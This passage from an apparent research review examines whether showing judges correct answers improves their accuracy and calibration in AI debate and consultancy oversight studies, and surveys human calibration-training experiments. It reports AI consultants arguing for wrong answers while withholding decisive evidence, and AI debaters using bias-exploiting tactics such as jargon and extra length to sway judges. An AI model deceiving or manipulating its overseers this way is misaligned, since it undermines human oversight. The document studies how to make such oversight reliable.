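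Consultancy left more room for improvement. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and in 14% the judge went along with such a consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence. A judge who learned after each session that the consultant had been lying might become more suspicious or ask better questions. The researchers doubt it is that simple, because when a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. If feedback helps judges more in consultancy than in debate, a study that reveals the answers will also understate the gap between the two protocols for overseers who don't have the answers.

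The judges were underconfident, though they were right more often when they reported higher confidence. In static debates, they reported at least 75% confidence on 65% of questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Since overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the remaining verdicts must have been right, although the judges reported at most 70% confidence in them.

Underconfidence is less harmful to an overseer than overconfidence, because sending too many correct verdicts for a second look is better than letting wrong ones through. Still, an overseer who accepted only verdicts with at least 75% confidence would set aside about a third of the debates, even though most of those verdicts would be correct.

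The judges also kept working without being shown the answers. The researchers collected 953 of the 987 verdicts they would have had if all 21 judges had finished their 47 questions. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the smaller experiments and the main study. The researchers changed the questions and the debaters from one experiment to the next, so a slow decline could have gone unnoticed, but the judges clearly did not give up. They earned $35 an hour, had to justify every verdict in writing, and had seen nine colleagues leave after the second week. Researchers who want to keep judges attentive without showing them answers could also require written justifications and select judges by the quality of their explanations. This may not work with anonymous workers paid a few cents per item.

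### Showing no answers at all

A stricter position is that judges should not see answers even during practice. Practice answers teach judges which signs go with the truth on easy questions, and those signs may be different on hard ones. On an easy question, an AI that argues for the wrong answer may have to contradict itself or use false quotes. A judge who learns to wait for such mistakes could do worse than an untrained judge when the arguments get better. Someone who holds this view would also doubt that easy questions tell us much about questions no human can answer.

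The cleanest way to follow this rule is to take one judgment from each person. Carro and colleagues did this with their 507 participants to avoid "cross-debate contamination effects", in which one debate influences how a person judges the next. Contamination can occur even when nobody reveals an answer. For example, a participant who has read a good debate about supersonic passenger flights of the 1970s will know that supersonic airliners existed when they judge the next debate on the subject.

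The procedure had no practice round, and the researchers never told participants the correct answer. Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, then between two more specific ones, and rated their confidence. They read three rounds of argument, answered an attention-check question, and chose again. The researchers recruited about 690 people, then excluded those who failed the attention check or finished too fast. They also dropped some others at random where one side of a belief had too many supporters.

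Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes how people judge related questions. They showed 89 participants a debate on one subtopic and then asked about another within the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first subtopic before the debate and 58.4% on the second after it. They took this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The worry about contamination is therefore reasonable, though their data do not establish it.

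Collecting only one judgment per person makes the results less precise. Only 92 participants judged an ordinary debate and 80 a consultancy. The two groups' accuracy afterwards differed by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The study's evidence for debate therefore rests on how much each group improved, which required asking participants for their opinions beforehand as well as afterwards. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from 21 people and could compare the protocols directly.

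The second drawback is that such a study measures how beginners perform. Accuracy of 57.6% would be too low for supervising anything, and nobody proposes giving oversight to people who have never judged a debate. The topics, the debaters and the judges' starting beliefs all differed from those of Khan and colleagues, so the gap between 57.6% and 88% does not measure the value of practice, though practice very likely explains some of it.

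Beginners who never see the correct answers also have no way to notice that a consultant has given them false confidence. In the study by Carro and colleagues, participants' average confidence rating rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, although their accuracy did not improve. After a debate, their confidence rose only from 58 to 68, and their accuracy improved too.

Defenders of the strict rule can point out that researchers can raise accuracy in other ways without a key, such as by combining verdicts. Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of several judges on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, and debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Since each judge had read a different transcript, part of this gain may come from averaging out bad debater performances. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three participants who had read the same debate and found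 that votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Weighting by confidence helps only if confident judges are more often right, which was true in both debate experiments. After a consultancy, where judges' confidence rises regardless of the truth, the same method could lower accuracy.

### What recent studies revealed, and when

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design between the two approaches. Its 369 participants judged AI debates about detective puzzles. Each completed one practice round with immediate feedback, then judged a single debate, with a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict. The bonus could reveal the answer, but only after the participant had finished judging. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias, such as needless jargon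 or extra length. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). One practice round with feedback evidently did not make people immune to them, but the study had no group that skipped the practice, so it can't show whether the practice helped.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people with strong opinions about COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true. They judged several claims each, about nine in debates and seven in consultancies, and the paper's main text does not mention showing them the correct answers.

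| Study | Judges | When judges saw correct answers | Confidence in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Groups of five, many questions each, with a chat assistant instead of debaters | After every question | About 5 points overconfident on exam questions |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, about 22 sessions each | After every session | Overconfident at 90% and above, mostly underconfident below |
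| Khan and colleagues | 21 people, about 45 verdicts each in the main study | After each of 24 easy practice questions, then never | Underconfident |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people, one verdict each | After one practice round | Rated on a seven-point scale, so not a probability |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 people, several verdicts each | None mentioned in the main text | Overconfident, most of all above 80% |
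| Carro and colleagues | 507 people, one verdict each | Never | Rated from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so not a probability |

Practice is not settled, and the six studies are a small sample. Michael et al. and Khan et al. explain why they chose their schedules for revealing answers. When a paper gives no schedule, readers cannot tell whether being told earlier answers improved judges' later verdicts, and anyone who repeats the experiment has to guess the schedule.

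The last column does not support a simple rule that showing judges more answers makes them better calibrated. Judges who saw every answer were overconfident at the top of the scale, as were the judges of the COVID-19 claims, who apparently saw none. Judges who saw answers only in practice, and had played a calibration game, were underconfident. This pattern might seem to suggest that a little training beforehand works better than constant correction.

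### Why the two debate studies cannot settle it

The most important comparison is between Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, because both asked judges hard questions about QuALITY science fiction stories the judges had not read. In the first study, judges of human debates were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. In the second, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Several differences between the studies other than feedback could produce this gap on their own.

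One difference between the two studies is the confidence scale. Khan and colleagues let their judges choose between 55% and 95% in steps of five points, while Michael and colleagues did not cap confidence at 95%. Suppose judges feel completely sure of a group of answers, and 96% of these turn out to be right. If the judges can report 100%, they are overconfident by 4 points, but if the scale stops at 95%, they are underconfident by 1 point. The cap explains only part of the contrast in calibration, because judges who are right 88% of the time would still be 7 points overconfident if the scale limited them to 95%.

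Errors in the answer key account for some of the remainder. Even a perfect judge would have got only about 92.5% of Michael and colleagues' questions right. A judge who understood a story perfectly and reported 95% confidence, without allowing for errors in the key, would therefore look overconfident despite sound reasoning. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had rated answerable and unambiguous, then reviewed each one by hand.

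The judges differed too. Michael and colleagues kept all their participants, while Khan and colleagues dropped nine of their 30 workers, and these nine were probably among the least accurate. Dropping the weakest judges raises average accuracy and, if the rest stay as confident as before, reduces overconfidence, even though nobody's judgment has improved. On the other hand, Michael and colleagues' participants, unlike Khan and colleagues' workers, had experience as debaters, which might have made them harder to fool.

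The two studies also used different debaters. Most of Michael and colleagues' debaters were students with competitive experience, who can make a false answer very convincing. In Khan and colleagues' study, language models wrote the arguments. Before each turn in the main study, the model drafted 16 versions, and another model picked the most persuasive. Michael and colleagues also ran some debates between AI models, which are a closer comparison, and judges there were also overconfident when they were 90% confident or more. So less convincing liars cannot alone explain why Khan and colleagues' judges were cautious. But GPT-4, as Michael and colleagues used it, was also bad at defending the truth. It quoted the story less and repeated itself, and judges were right in only 78% of its debates, against 88% in the later study.

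The judges in the first study also chose when to stop, which may have raised their confidence. If judges' confidence varies from round to round, partly by chance, and they stop when it is high, the confidence they report will often be a chance peak. Judges who read a fixed three rounds report whatever they believe at the end. Neither study tested this effect.

Even without these differences, comparing the two studies would not be a comparison of feedback with no feedback, because judges in the second study received practice answers and played a calibration game before the main study began. If the second group was better calibrated because of its training, the cause could be the game, the early answers or the lack of later ones, and the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

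## Does feedback improve calibration? Evidence from forecasting and knowledge tests

Neither debate study compared two groups of judges who differed only in the feedback they got. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have run many such experiments on other tasks. Their participants answered quiz questions, predicted football results or guessed the age of works of art, with no expert trying to mislead them. These experiments can show how feedback affects calibration in general, but not how much of the effect would carry over to judging debates.

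### Two hundred questions and a graph

Later researchers usually start from *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated the probability that each answer was right. After each session, they received a calibration graph of their results and figures such as their Brier score and overconfidence, and discussed them with the experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same pattern.

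Lichtenstein and Fischhoff note in a follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), that the participants never learned the correct answer to any question. A summary of their results was enough to improve their calibration.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained only 24 people across the two experiments, and about a third of all participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. They also said they did not know why the training worked as well as it did. The speed of the improvement suggests that people learned a simple correction, such as saying 80% when they felt 90% sure. Learning to tell right answers from wrong ones would presumably take longer. The gains carried over to some related tasks but not to others.

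*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared four kinds of feedback. Participants forecast the results of 55 football games in each of four sessions and got feedback before each of the last three. One group learned only the outcomes, another got calibration feedback, and a third got feedback on resolution (also called discrimination). The fourth got covariance feedback, which splits the Brier score differently, into three parts: average overconfidence, the gap between a person's confidence when right and when wrong, and leftover variation.

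Only calibration feedback improved calibration. Learning the outcomes had very little effect, and the other two kinds of feedback did not do much better. The improvement again came in a single step, but this time between the second and third sessions, so one round of feedback had not been enough. This may be because each round followed only 55 new forecasts, about a quarter of the number of questions Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants had answered before their first feedback.

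### How many judgments a calibration curve needs

Suppose a judge wants to know whether their answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time or only 65%, and considers the two equally likely. A right answer would raise the probability of good calibration from 50% to 55%, while a wrong answer would lower it from 50% to 36%. On average, the judge would need about 50 answers at 80% confidence before the odds reached 20 to 1 in favour of the true possibility. Few people keep such a tally in their heads, particularly when they also give answers at 60%, 70% and 90%.

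A calibration graph does the counting for them, but it needs plenty of answers too. If $n$ answers have the same confidence and a share $a$ of such answers is right in the long run, the observed share will usually fall within this distance of $a$:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The table applies the formula to a person who is right 75% of the time and spreads their answers evenly over six confidence levels, from 50% to 100%. The middle column gives the margin of error with all the answers pooled, which is enough to estimate overall overconfidence. The last column gives the margin of error for a typical point on the curve.

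| Answers per person | Margin on overall overconfidence | Margin on each point of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±17 points | ±42 points |
| 50 | ±12 points | ±29 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±21 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±15 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±7 points |

With 200 answers, a person can find out that they are 10 percentage points overconfident overall, but the details of their calibration curve are still mostly noise. It would take about 430 answers to place every point on the curve within 10 percentage points of its true position. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had about 22 sessions each, and those in the main study by Khan and colleagues gave about 45 verdicts each. Researchers can pool the verdicts of all their judges to get a usable curve for the group, but if half the judges are overconfident and half underconfident, the pooled curve may look fine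 and still be poor feedback for both halves.

Revealed answers can still matter for calibration when many questions share the same unknown. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, worked out when a person with consistent probabilities should expect to be well calibrated. A person who never sees the outcomes, and who regards the events as interchangeable, can expect this only if they also regard the events as independent, meaning that learning one outcome would not change their probabilities for the others.

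For example, suppose someone judges 100 statements by the same stranger, and thinks the stranger is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. They should be 70% confident in every statement. But the share of true statements will be near 90% or near 50%, so their confidence will be off by about 20 points even though they reasoned perfectly. If they saw whether each statement was true, they would probably know which kind of stranger they were judging after about ten statements. They would then be well calibrated because they had learned about the stranger, whether or not they had become better at using probabilities. Kadane and Lichtenstein thought that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced".

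### Calibration and knowledge of the subject

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether one kind of training could improve both at once. They recruited 84 psychology students who knew little about art and showed them 100 slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard and half were easy; people in a trial run had averaged 60% correct on the hard ones and 80% on the easy ones.

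The students then spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups. The 29 in the performance feedback group each got a calibration graph of their 100 judgments. An experimenter spent two to five minutes explaining the graph and, where it applied, advised the student to avoid extreme probabilities. Each student had to repeat the advice before leaving. The 30 in the environmental feedback group heard a lecture on how to recognise the art of each period and took a quiz on 20 of the slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

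| Hard slides, before → after | Calibration graph | Art lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence | 19 → 11 points | 18 → 18 points | 19 → 17 points |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

The calibration graph lowered overconfidence on the hard slides by 8 points, about 6 points more than the drop in the untrained group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.05). On the easy slides, students went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident. Their discrimination did not improve. They mainly stopped giving extreme probabilities, and most of their judgments now lay between 30% and 70%.

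The lecture improved discrimination and accuracy but not calibration. On the hard slides, average confidence rose from about 75% to about 90%, as much as accuracy did. On the easy slides, confidence rose more than accuracy, so overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the students reasonably assumed they had learned a lot, because the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules and they had no way to check their progress.

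The lecture also lowered the Brier score on the hard slides by more than the graph did. It could do this without changing calibration because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well.

Stone and Opel also reviewed experiments on outcome feedback, which had conflicting results. In 1987, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not were overconfident. In 1997, Stankov and Crawford found that seeing the answers to a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they came to think they were doing better than they were. That same year, Petrusic and Baranski found that outcome feedback improved calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one.

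Stone and Opel argue that telling people the correct answers improves calibration if it gives them an accurate idea of how well they are doing. Learning that five answers in a row were unexpectedly wrong can do that, but it can also make people underestimate their ability, because the feedback depends on which questions the researcher picked. A researcher who trains judges on unusually tricky practice questions could make them underconfident in the study itself.

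### A summary that people have to work with

Calibration feedback does not always work either. The experiments in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) suggest that people need to do more than look at it. Participants played a lawyer predicting whether each potential juror thought that terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their own lives. The jurors were real respondents to a national survey, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age and how often they attended religious services. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction from 50% to 100%. Some could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was more accurate than most people's own judgment.

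The first experiment (114 students) tested outcome feedback. Half the students saw the true answer after each of 120 training judgments, and no one saw answers during the 60 test judgments that followed. In the test, students who lacked the equation were overconfident by 13 points with feedback and 15 points without it. Students who had the equation were overconfident by 11 points with feedback and 12 points without it. Neither difference was significant. The results are consistent with a true reduction of up to about 5 points, but seeing 120 answers clearly did not come close to eliminating overconfidence.

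The students did learn something from the answers, though. Sieck and Arkes asked those with the equation to look back over the test and estimate how often they had been right. For choices that matched the equation's, students who had seen answers in training estimated 66%, against 77% for those who had not. For choices that differed, the estimates were 49% and 61%. Outcome feedback made students more modest about their overall record, but they were about as confident as the others in their judgment of each juror. An overseer's confidence matters case by case, so a more modest estimate of their overall record would not help much.

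In the second experiment, 148 paid volunteers all saw the answers in training. When training ended, some of them saw a bar chart of their average confidence beside their accuracy, and had to say whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This did not significantly reduce overconfidence, which was about 6 points with the chart and 7 or 8 without. Sieck and Arkes thought people might have dismissed the chart as the result of an unusually tricky set of jurors, or ignored it.

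The third experiment (75 students) made the chart harder to ignore. After it disappeared, students had to enter from memory their average confidence, their accuracy, and the direction and amount by which they should adjust their confidence. They could not continue until every entry was correct. They did not see the answers to individual questions. On the test, they were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 10 for students without this feedback, a significant difference.

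Overconfidence fell because accuracy rose from 64% to 68%, while confidence averaged 74% in both groups. Students who had worked through the chart were more accurate because they looked at the equation on 68% of the test cases instead of 48%. But when Sieck and Arkes ran a smaller check without the equation, the same exercise lowered confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% while accuracy hardly differed (56.1% without the exercise and 57.7% with it). Overconfidence was therefore about 18 points without the exercise and 13 with it. In both cases, the best feedback in these experiments removed 4 or 5 points of overconfidence and left more than that.

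### Lower confidence or better judgment

Several results suggest that most calibration training works crudely, by teaching people to shift all their confidence figures by the same amount. Subtracting 10 points from every figure improves the calibration of someone whose figures were 10 points too high, but worsens it for someone who was already well calibrated.

In their follow-up study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 questions to 15 people they had trained between three months and a year earlier, 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts were psychologists who had studied calibration (including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff) and their assistants. The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, and which of two historical events came first. The untrained group was 6 points overconfident, the trained group 3 points underconfident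 and the experts 7 points underconfident. Apparently the experts tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became underconfident.

The untrained people said they were completely certain of 22% of their answers, and 85% of those were right. The trained people claimed certainty on only 10%, and 96% of those were right. Training had taught them to reserve 100% confidence for answers they knew, which would be valuable in an overseer.

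Training did not make people better at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into easy and hard ones and calculated how much confidence changed between them, compared with accuracy:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{confidence on easy}-\text{confidence on hard}}{\text{accuracy on easy}-\text{accuracy on hard}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that confidence fell as much as accuracy did on the hard questions. The average was 0.37 for the untrained group, 0.30 for the trained group and 0.60 for the experts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warned that the trained group might have looked well calibrated only because the test was about as difficult as the questions they had trained on.

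Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, saw the same weakness in professionals. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course that lasted three to four hours and included six calibration tests. After each test, they saw the correct answers and a comparison of their expected and actual scores. They also learned techniques for questioning their own confidence, such as imagining that their answer was wrong and explaining why. In another exercise, they chose between betting on their answer and betting on a wheel whose chance of winning equaled their stated confidence, then adjusted that confidence until they had no preference.

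The analysts took a test on the populations of large cities about a week before the course and again a few days after it. Some questions were true-or-false statements with a confidence rating, and others asked for a range that the analyst was 90% sure contained the true figure. The ranges were far too narrow. Across both tests, only about 56% of them contained the true figure, while on the true-or-false questions the analysts were underconfident by an average of 12 points.

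After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better, but they had become significantly more underconfident on the true-or-false questions, where they were already too cautious. Averaging the two kinds of question would have made the course look very successful, because average overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. People who improved more on one kind of question did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made everyone less confident without making them better at sensing when they were right.

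The study had no control group, so some of the change could come from taking a similar test twice. The analysts were slightly less accurate on the second set of true-or-false questions (76% against 80%), so easier questions are a less likely explanation for a growing gap between confidence and accuracy. The course taught trainees that they were probably overconfident and dealt mostly with that error.

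Choosing between two answers, as a debate judge does, is much more like answering the true-or-false questions than giving the ranges. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident after playing a calibration game, possibly because the game made them more cautious in general. This is a guess, because nobody measured their calibration on similar questions immediately before and after the game. A researcher who plans to train judges could measure their calibration first and train only the overconfident ones to lower their confidence.

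### Computer training without a coach

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's method requires an experimenter's time for each participant, and several groups have tried to replace the experimenter with software. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Training on general questions in the app took less than half an hour. The more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores.

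This result comes from comparing students who were matched on measured characteristics. The students could still have differed in other ways that affected their forecasts, such as how much they cared about the tournament. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

Martin and Mandel (2025) ran a much larger test in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, with 610 people in one experiment and 871 in the other. Participants chose which of two urban areas had more people and stated their confidence. A control group got no feedback. An outcome feedback group learned after each question whether they were right and, after each block of questions, what percentage they had got right. A performance feedback group got all of this plus a score after each question and, after each block, a summary of how overconfident or underconfident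 they were overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration in either experiment.

The score came from the Practical scoring rule, a version of the logarithmic rule designed to be more intuitive for people in training. The ordinary logarithmic score is awkward for learners because even a right answer gets a negative number. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores −0.32 and a wrong one −2.32. Adding 1 to every score fixes this. A right answer at 80% then scores +0.68 and a wrong one −1.32, while a 50% guess scores 0 either way. Adding a constant does not change which reported probability scores best on average, so the rule remains proper.

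With this shifted score, as with the one that Khan and colleagues' workers misread, overclaiming still raises the score on most individual questions. Someone who believes an answer is 80% likely to be right but claims 95% scores +0.93 instead of +0.68 on four questions out of five. On the fifth they score −3.32, which lowers their average from 0.28 to 0.08 but is easy to blame on bad luck.

Martin and Mandel's experiments were large enough to detect fairly small effects. If they divided the participants evenly, the bigger experiment had about 290 people in each group and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. In Stone and Opel's experiment, the graph's effect on overconfidence was about 0.55 standard deviations on the hard slides. Martin and Mandel's experiments would almost certainly have detected an effect that large.

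The summary may have failed because people only had to read it. They also only had to read most of the information in Sieck and Arkes's bar chart, which failed too, whereas the feedback that worked in the smaller experiments came with a conversation or questions to answer from memory. The online participants may also have had little overconfidence to correct, since the intelligence analysts were underconfident on similar two-choice questions about city populations. Finally, small early experiments tend to overstate effects, because journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones.

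Martin and Mandel found that people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a questionnaire measure of willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better calibrated overall but did not improve more from block to block. Choosing judges who are already well calibrated may therefore do more for calibration than a short computer course. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that about a third of people needed no training on some tasks also supports this.

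### Years of forecasts with known results

Laboratory experiments last a few weeks at most, so they might miss what people learn from years of feedback. Plous notes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence, and that they all get regular feedback on their judgments. Weather forecasters make similar predictions every day and learn the results almost at once.

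Weather forecasters and expert bridge players differ from ordinary people in more than the feedback they get. Bridge players who keep misjudging their chances lose, and many presumably quit before they become experts. Stone and Opel count meteorology among the few fields that explicitly train people in calibration, and they attribute the poorer calibration of doctors and clinical psychologists to the lack of such training. So the good calibration of weather forecasters is not evidence that seeing daily outcomes is enough on its own to produce it.

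The Good Judgment Project allows a better test because it assigned some of these advantages at random. It was one of five research teams in a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence services' research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of its volunteers made over three years. The 344 questions were about world events, such as whether a particular cardinal would become pope. Forecasters answered 65 questions on average and could update each forecast as often as they liked.

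The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and randomly chose some to take an hour of training in probability. The training covered base rates, averaging several opinions, and the dangers of overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a short quiz with confidence ratings and feedback.

| Condition | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
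|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training cut overconfidence by a little over 2 points for the rest of the year, mainly by lowering confidence, while teamwork mainly raised accuracy. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained forecasters also had Brier scores 6% to 12% better in each of the first three years. Many earlier training studies tested students only once, on tasks they had little reason to care about. These gains lasted for months in motivated adults, so they are good evidence that the effects of brief training can last.

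The results are less useful for judging the effect of feedback because every forecaster received it. Once ten questions had closed, forecasters could see their average Brier score and leaderboard rank, which were updated whenever another question closed. Forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as newcomers, whereas they should have been better calibrated if seeing results steadily improved calibration, although the people who came back each year were probably keener.

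Even untrained people working alone were only 4 points overconfident, compared with 15 or more for untrained students in some of the laboratory experiments. Selection probably accounts for much of the difference. The volunteers came through professional societies, research centres and science blogs, and 63% had a master's degree or doctorate. Most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. They could also skip a question and receive their group's median score, which rewarded skipping questions on which they had nothing to add.

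Feedback and selection still did not eliminate overconfidence. Forecasters were completely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those were right. At 95% confidence, they were right 90% of the time. Accuracy dropped at the top of the scale in all four conditions, even among trained teams, and the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues made the same error.

### Which feedback works, and by how much

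| Study | People | Task | Feedback or training | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | 24 in two experiments | General knowledge | Personal graph and discussion, no answers | Considerable improvement, nearly all after one round |
| Benson and Önkal | Four feedback groups | Football results | Outcomes, or one of three kinds of summary | Only the calibration summary helped |
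| Stone and Opel | 84 | Dating works of art | Personal graph and short talk | 8 points less overconfidence on hard slides (2 without training) |
| Sieck and Arkes | 114, 148 and 75 | Predicting survey answers | Outcomes, then a bar chart, then a chart with questions from memory | No significant effect from the first two, 4 points less overconfidence from the last |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 153 | Football results | App, under 30 minutes | Modest improvement |
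| Kelly and Mandel | 70 | City populations | Course with answers and summaries | Better ranges, worse underconfidence on two-choice questions |
| Martin and Mandel | 610 and 871 | City populations | Outcomes, or outcomes with scores and summaries | None |
| Moore and colleagues | 2,860 | World events | One hour of training, with outcome scores for everyone | About 2 points less overconfidence |

Calibration feedback can reduce overconfidence by roughly 4 to 8 points. It has done so when people were clearly overconfident to begin with, received a summary of at least 60 of their own judgments on similar questions, and had to discuss that summary or answer questions about it. Summaries that people only read on a screen have failed as often as they have worked. Nearly all the gain comes early, so many rounds of feedback have little advantage over one or two good ones.

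The evidence for outcome feedback is weaker. It did little or nothing for calibration in experiments by Benson and Önkal, Sieck and Arkes, and Martin and Mandel, which together cover sport, opinions and geography. Feedback on every trial did improve calibration in Haddara and Rahnev's perceptual experiments, where the task was short, uniform and repeated over several days. Kelly and Mandel list other positive results, including an experiment by Du and colleagues in which adding calibration feedback to outcome feedback brought no further benefit. Answers seem most likely to help when questions are alike and plentiful, or when they shock someone who thought the task was easy. Debate studies don't meet the first condition, because their sessions are few, long and varied.

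The supposed effect on confidence is therefore a weak reason to reveal every answer in oversight studies. Researchers who mainly want well-calibrated judges would do better to give them a couple of hundred short practice questions, go through a graph of the results with each judge, and check that underconfident judges do not become even less confident. This training would not require showing judges any correct answers. It would probably not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since that improved only when people learned about the subject itself.

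## Do the gains survive harder questions and the end of feedback?

Both ways of showing judges the answers rely on transfer. Judges who see every answer have to keep their skill once the answers stop, and judges who see answers only to easy questions have to be able to use what they learn on hard ones. Experiments on confidence have usually found that gains transfer, but are smaller than they were during training.

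### From one kind of question to another

After training people in calibration, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested them on tasks they had not practised, as they describe in a 1982 review with Lawrence Phillips. The training helped a little when the questions were harder or easier, covered other subjects, or offered four answers instead of two. It did not help people give ranges for unknown quantities or judge whether a European or an American had written a sample of handwriting.

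The handwriting result is more worrying for oversight. The skill did not carry over to that task, even though it had the same format as the training, with two possible answers and a probability. Debate transcripts, like handwriting samples, have to be interpreted on the spot, while quiz questions mostly test memory.

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether general calibration training would help people in their own field. The 54 participants, all students or recent graduates of a petroleum engineering school, gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the true figure. Twenty-five then received a document with their calibration curve, a comparison with the other participants and advice on giving wider ranges.

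On new general-knowledge questions, the share of the trained group's ranges that contained the true figure rose from 42% to about 60%. On petroleum engineering questions, the share was about 50%, no better than the control group's. The trained students kept about half of their gain relative to their own starting point, but none of it relative to the control group. The groups were small, and the researchers moved two students who failed a quiz about the feedback into the control group, so the experiment can't settle which comparison is right.

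Babadimas and colleagues suspect that the students did not realise the training applied to engineering questions too. They suggest telling people to use it, which an oversight study could easily do. They also found that students who had already taken a course that taught calibration were no better calibrated than the rest, so any benefit from that course had apparently worn off.

Some results are more encouraging. Babadimas and colleagues cite an experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose in which training on general-knowledge questions reduced overconfidence in eyewitness memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trained students on general questions and saw a modest improvement in their football forecasts. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, people did a perceptual task over eight sessions, with feedback either on their accuracy or on how well their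 confidence matched it. The people given feedback on their confidence got better at matching it to their accuracy, and the improvement carried over to a memory task they had not practised. But Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 after fixing two flaws, including the lack of rewards in the first session. They found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

People's general level of confidence seems to transfer more easily than skill. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* reports an experiment in which people practised telling letters apart or judging the colour of dots, while researchers skewed their feedback in one of two directions. The skew changed how confident people were in a later test, both on the same task (p = 0.006) and on the other one (p = 0.036), without changing their accuracy. Misleading feedback can therefore distort people's confidence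 on new tasks, which is a risk if the answer key has errors or the practice questions are unusually tricky.

### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Stone and Opel give rough boundaries for this hard–easy effect. People are overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time, underconfident on those they get right 80–100% of the time, and best calibrated in between.

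Researchers can exaggerate the effect by sorting questions by how many participants got them right. Some questions will then count as hard only because participants were unlucky, and nobody's confidence could have reflected that. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this in their follow-up study by sorting the questions in advance. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of two cities, and they counted it as hard if the numbers were close. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Ten of the 12 untrained people were underconfident on the easy questions, although the group was overconfident overall. Even when people said 50%, a pure guess, they were right about 60% of the time on easy questions.

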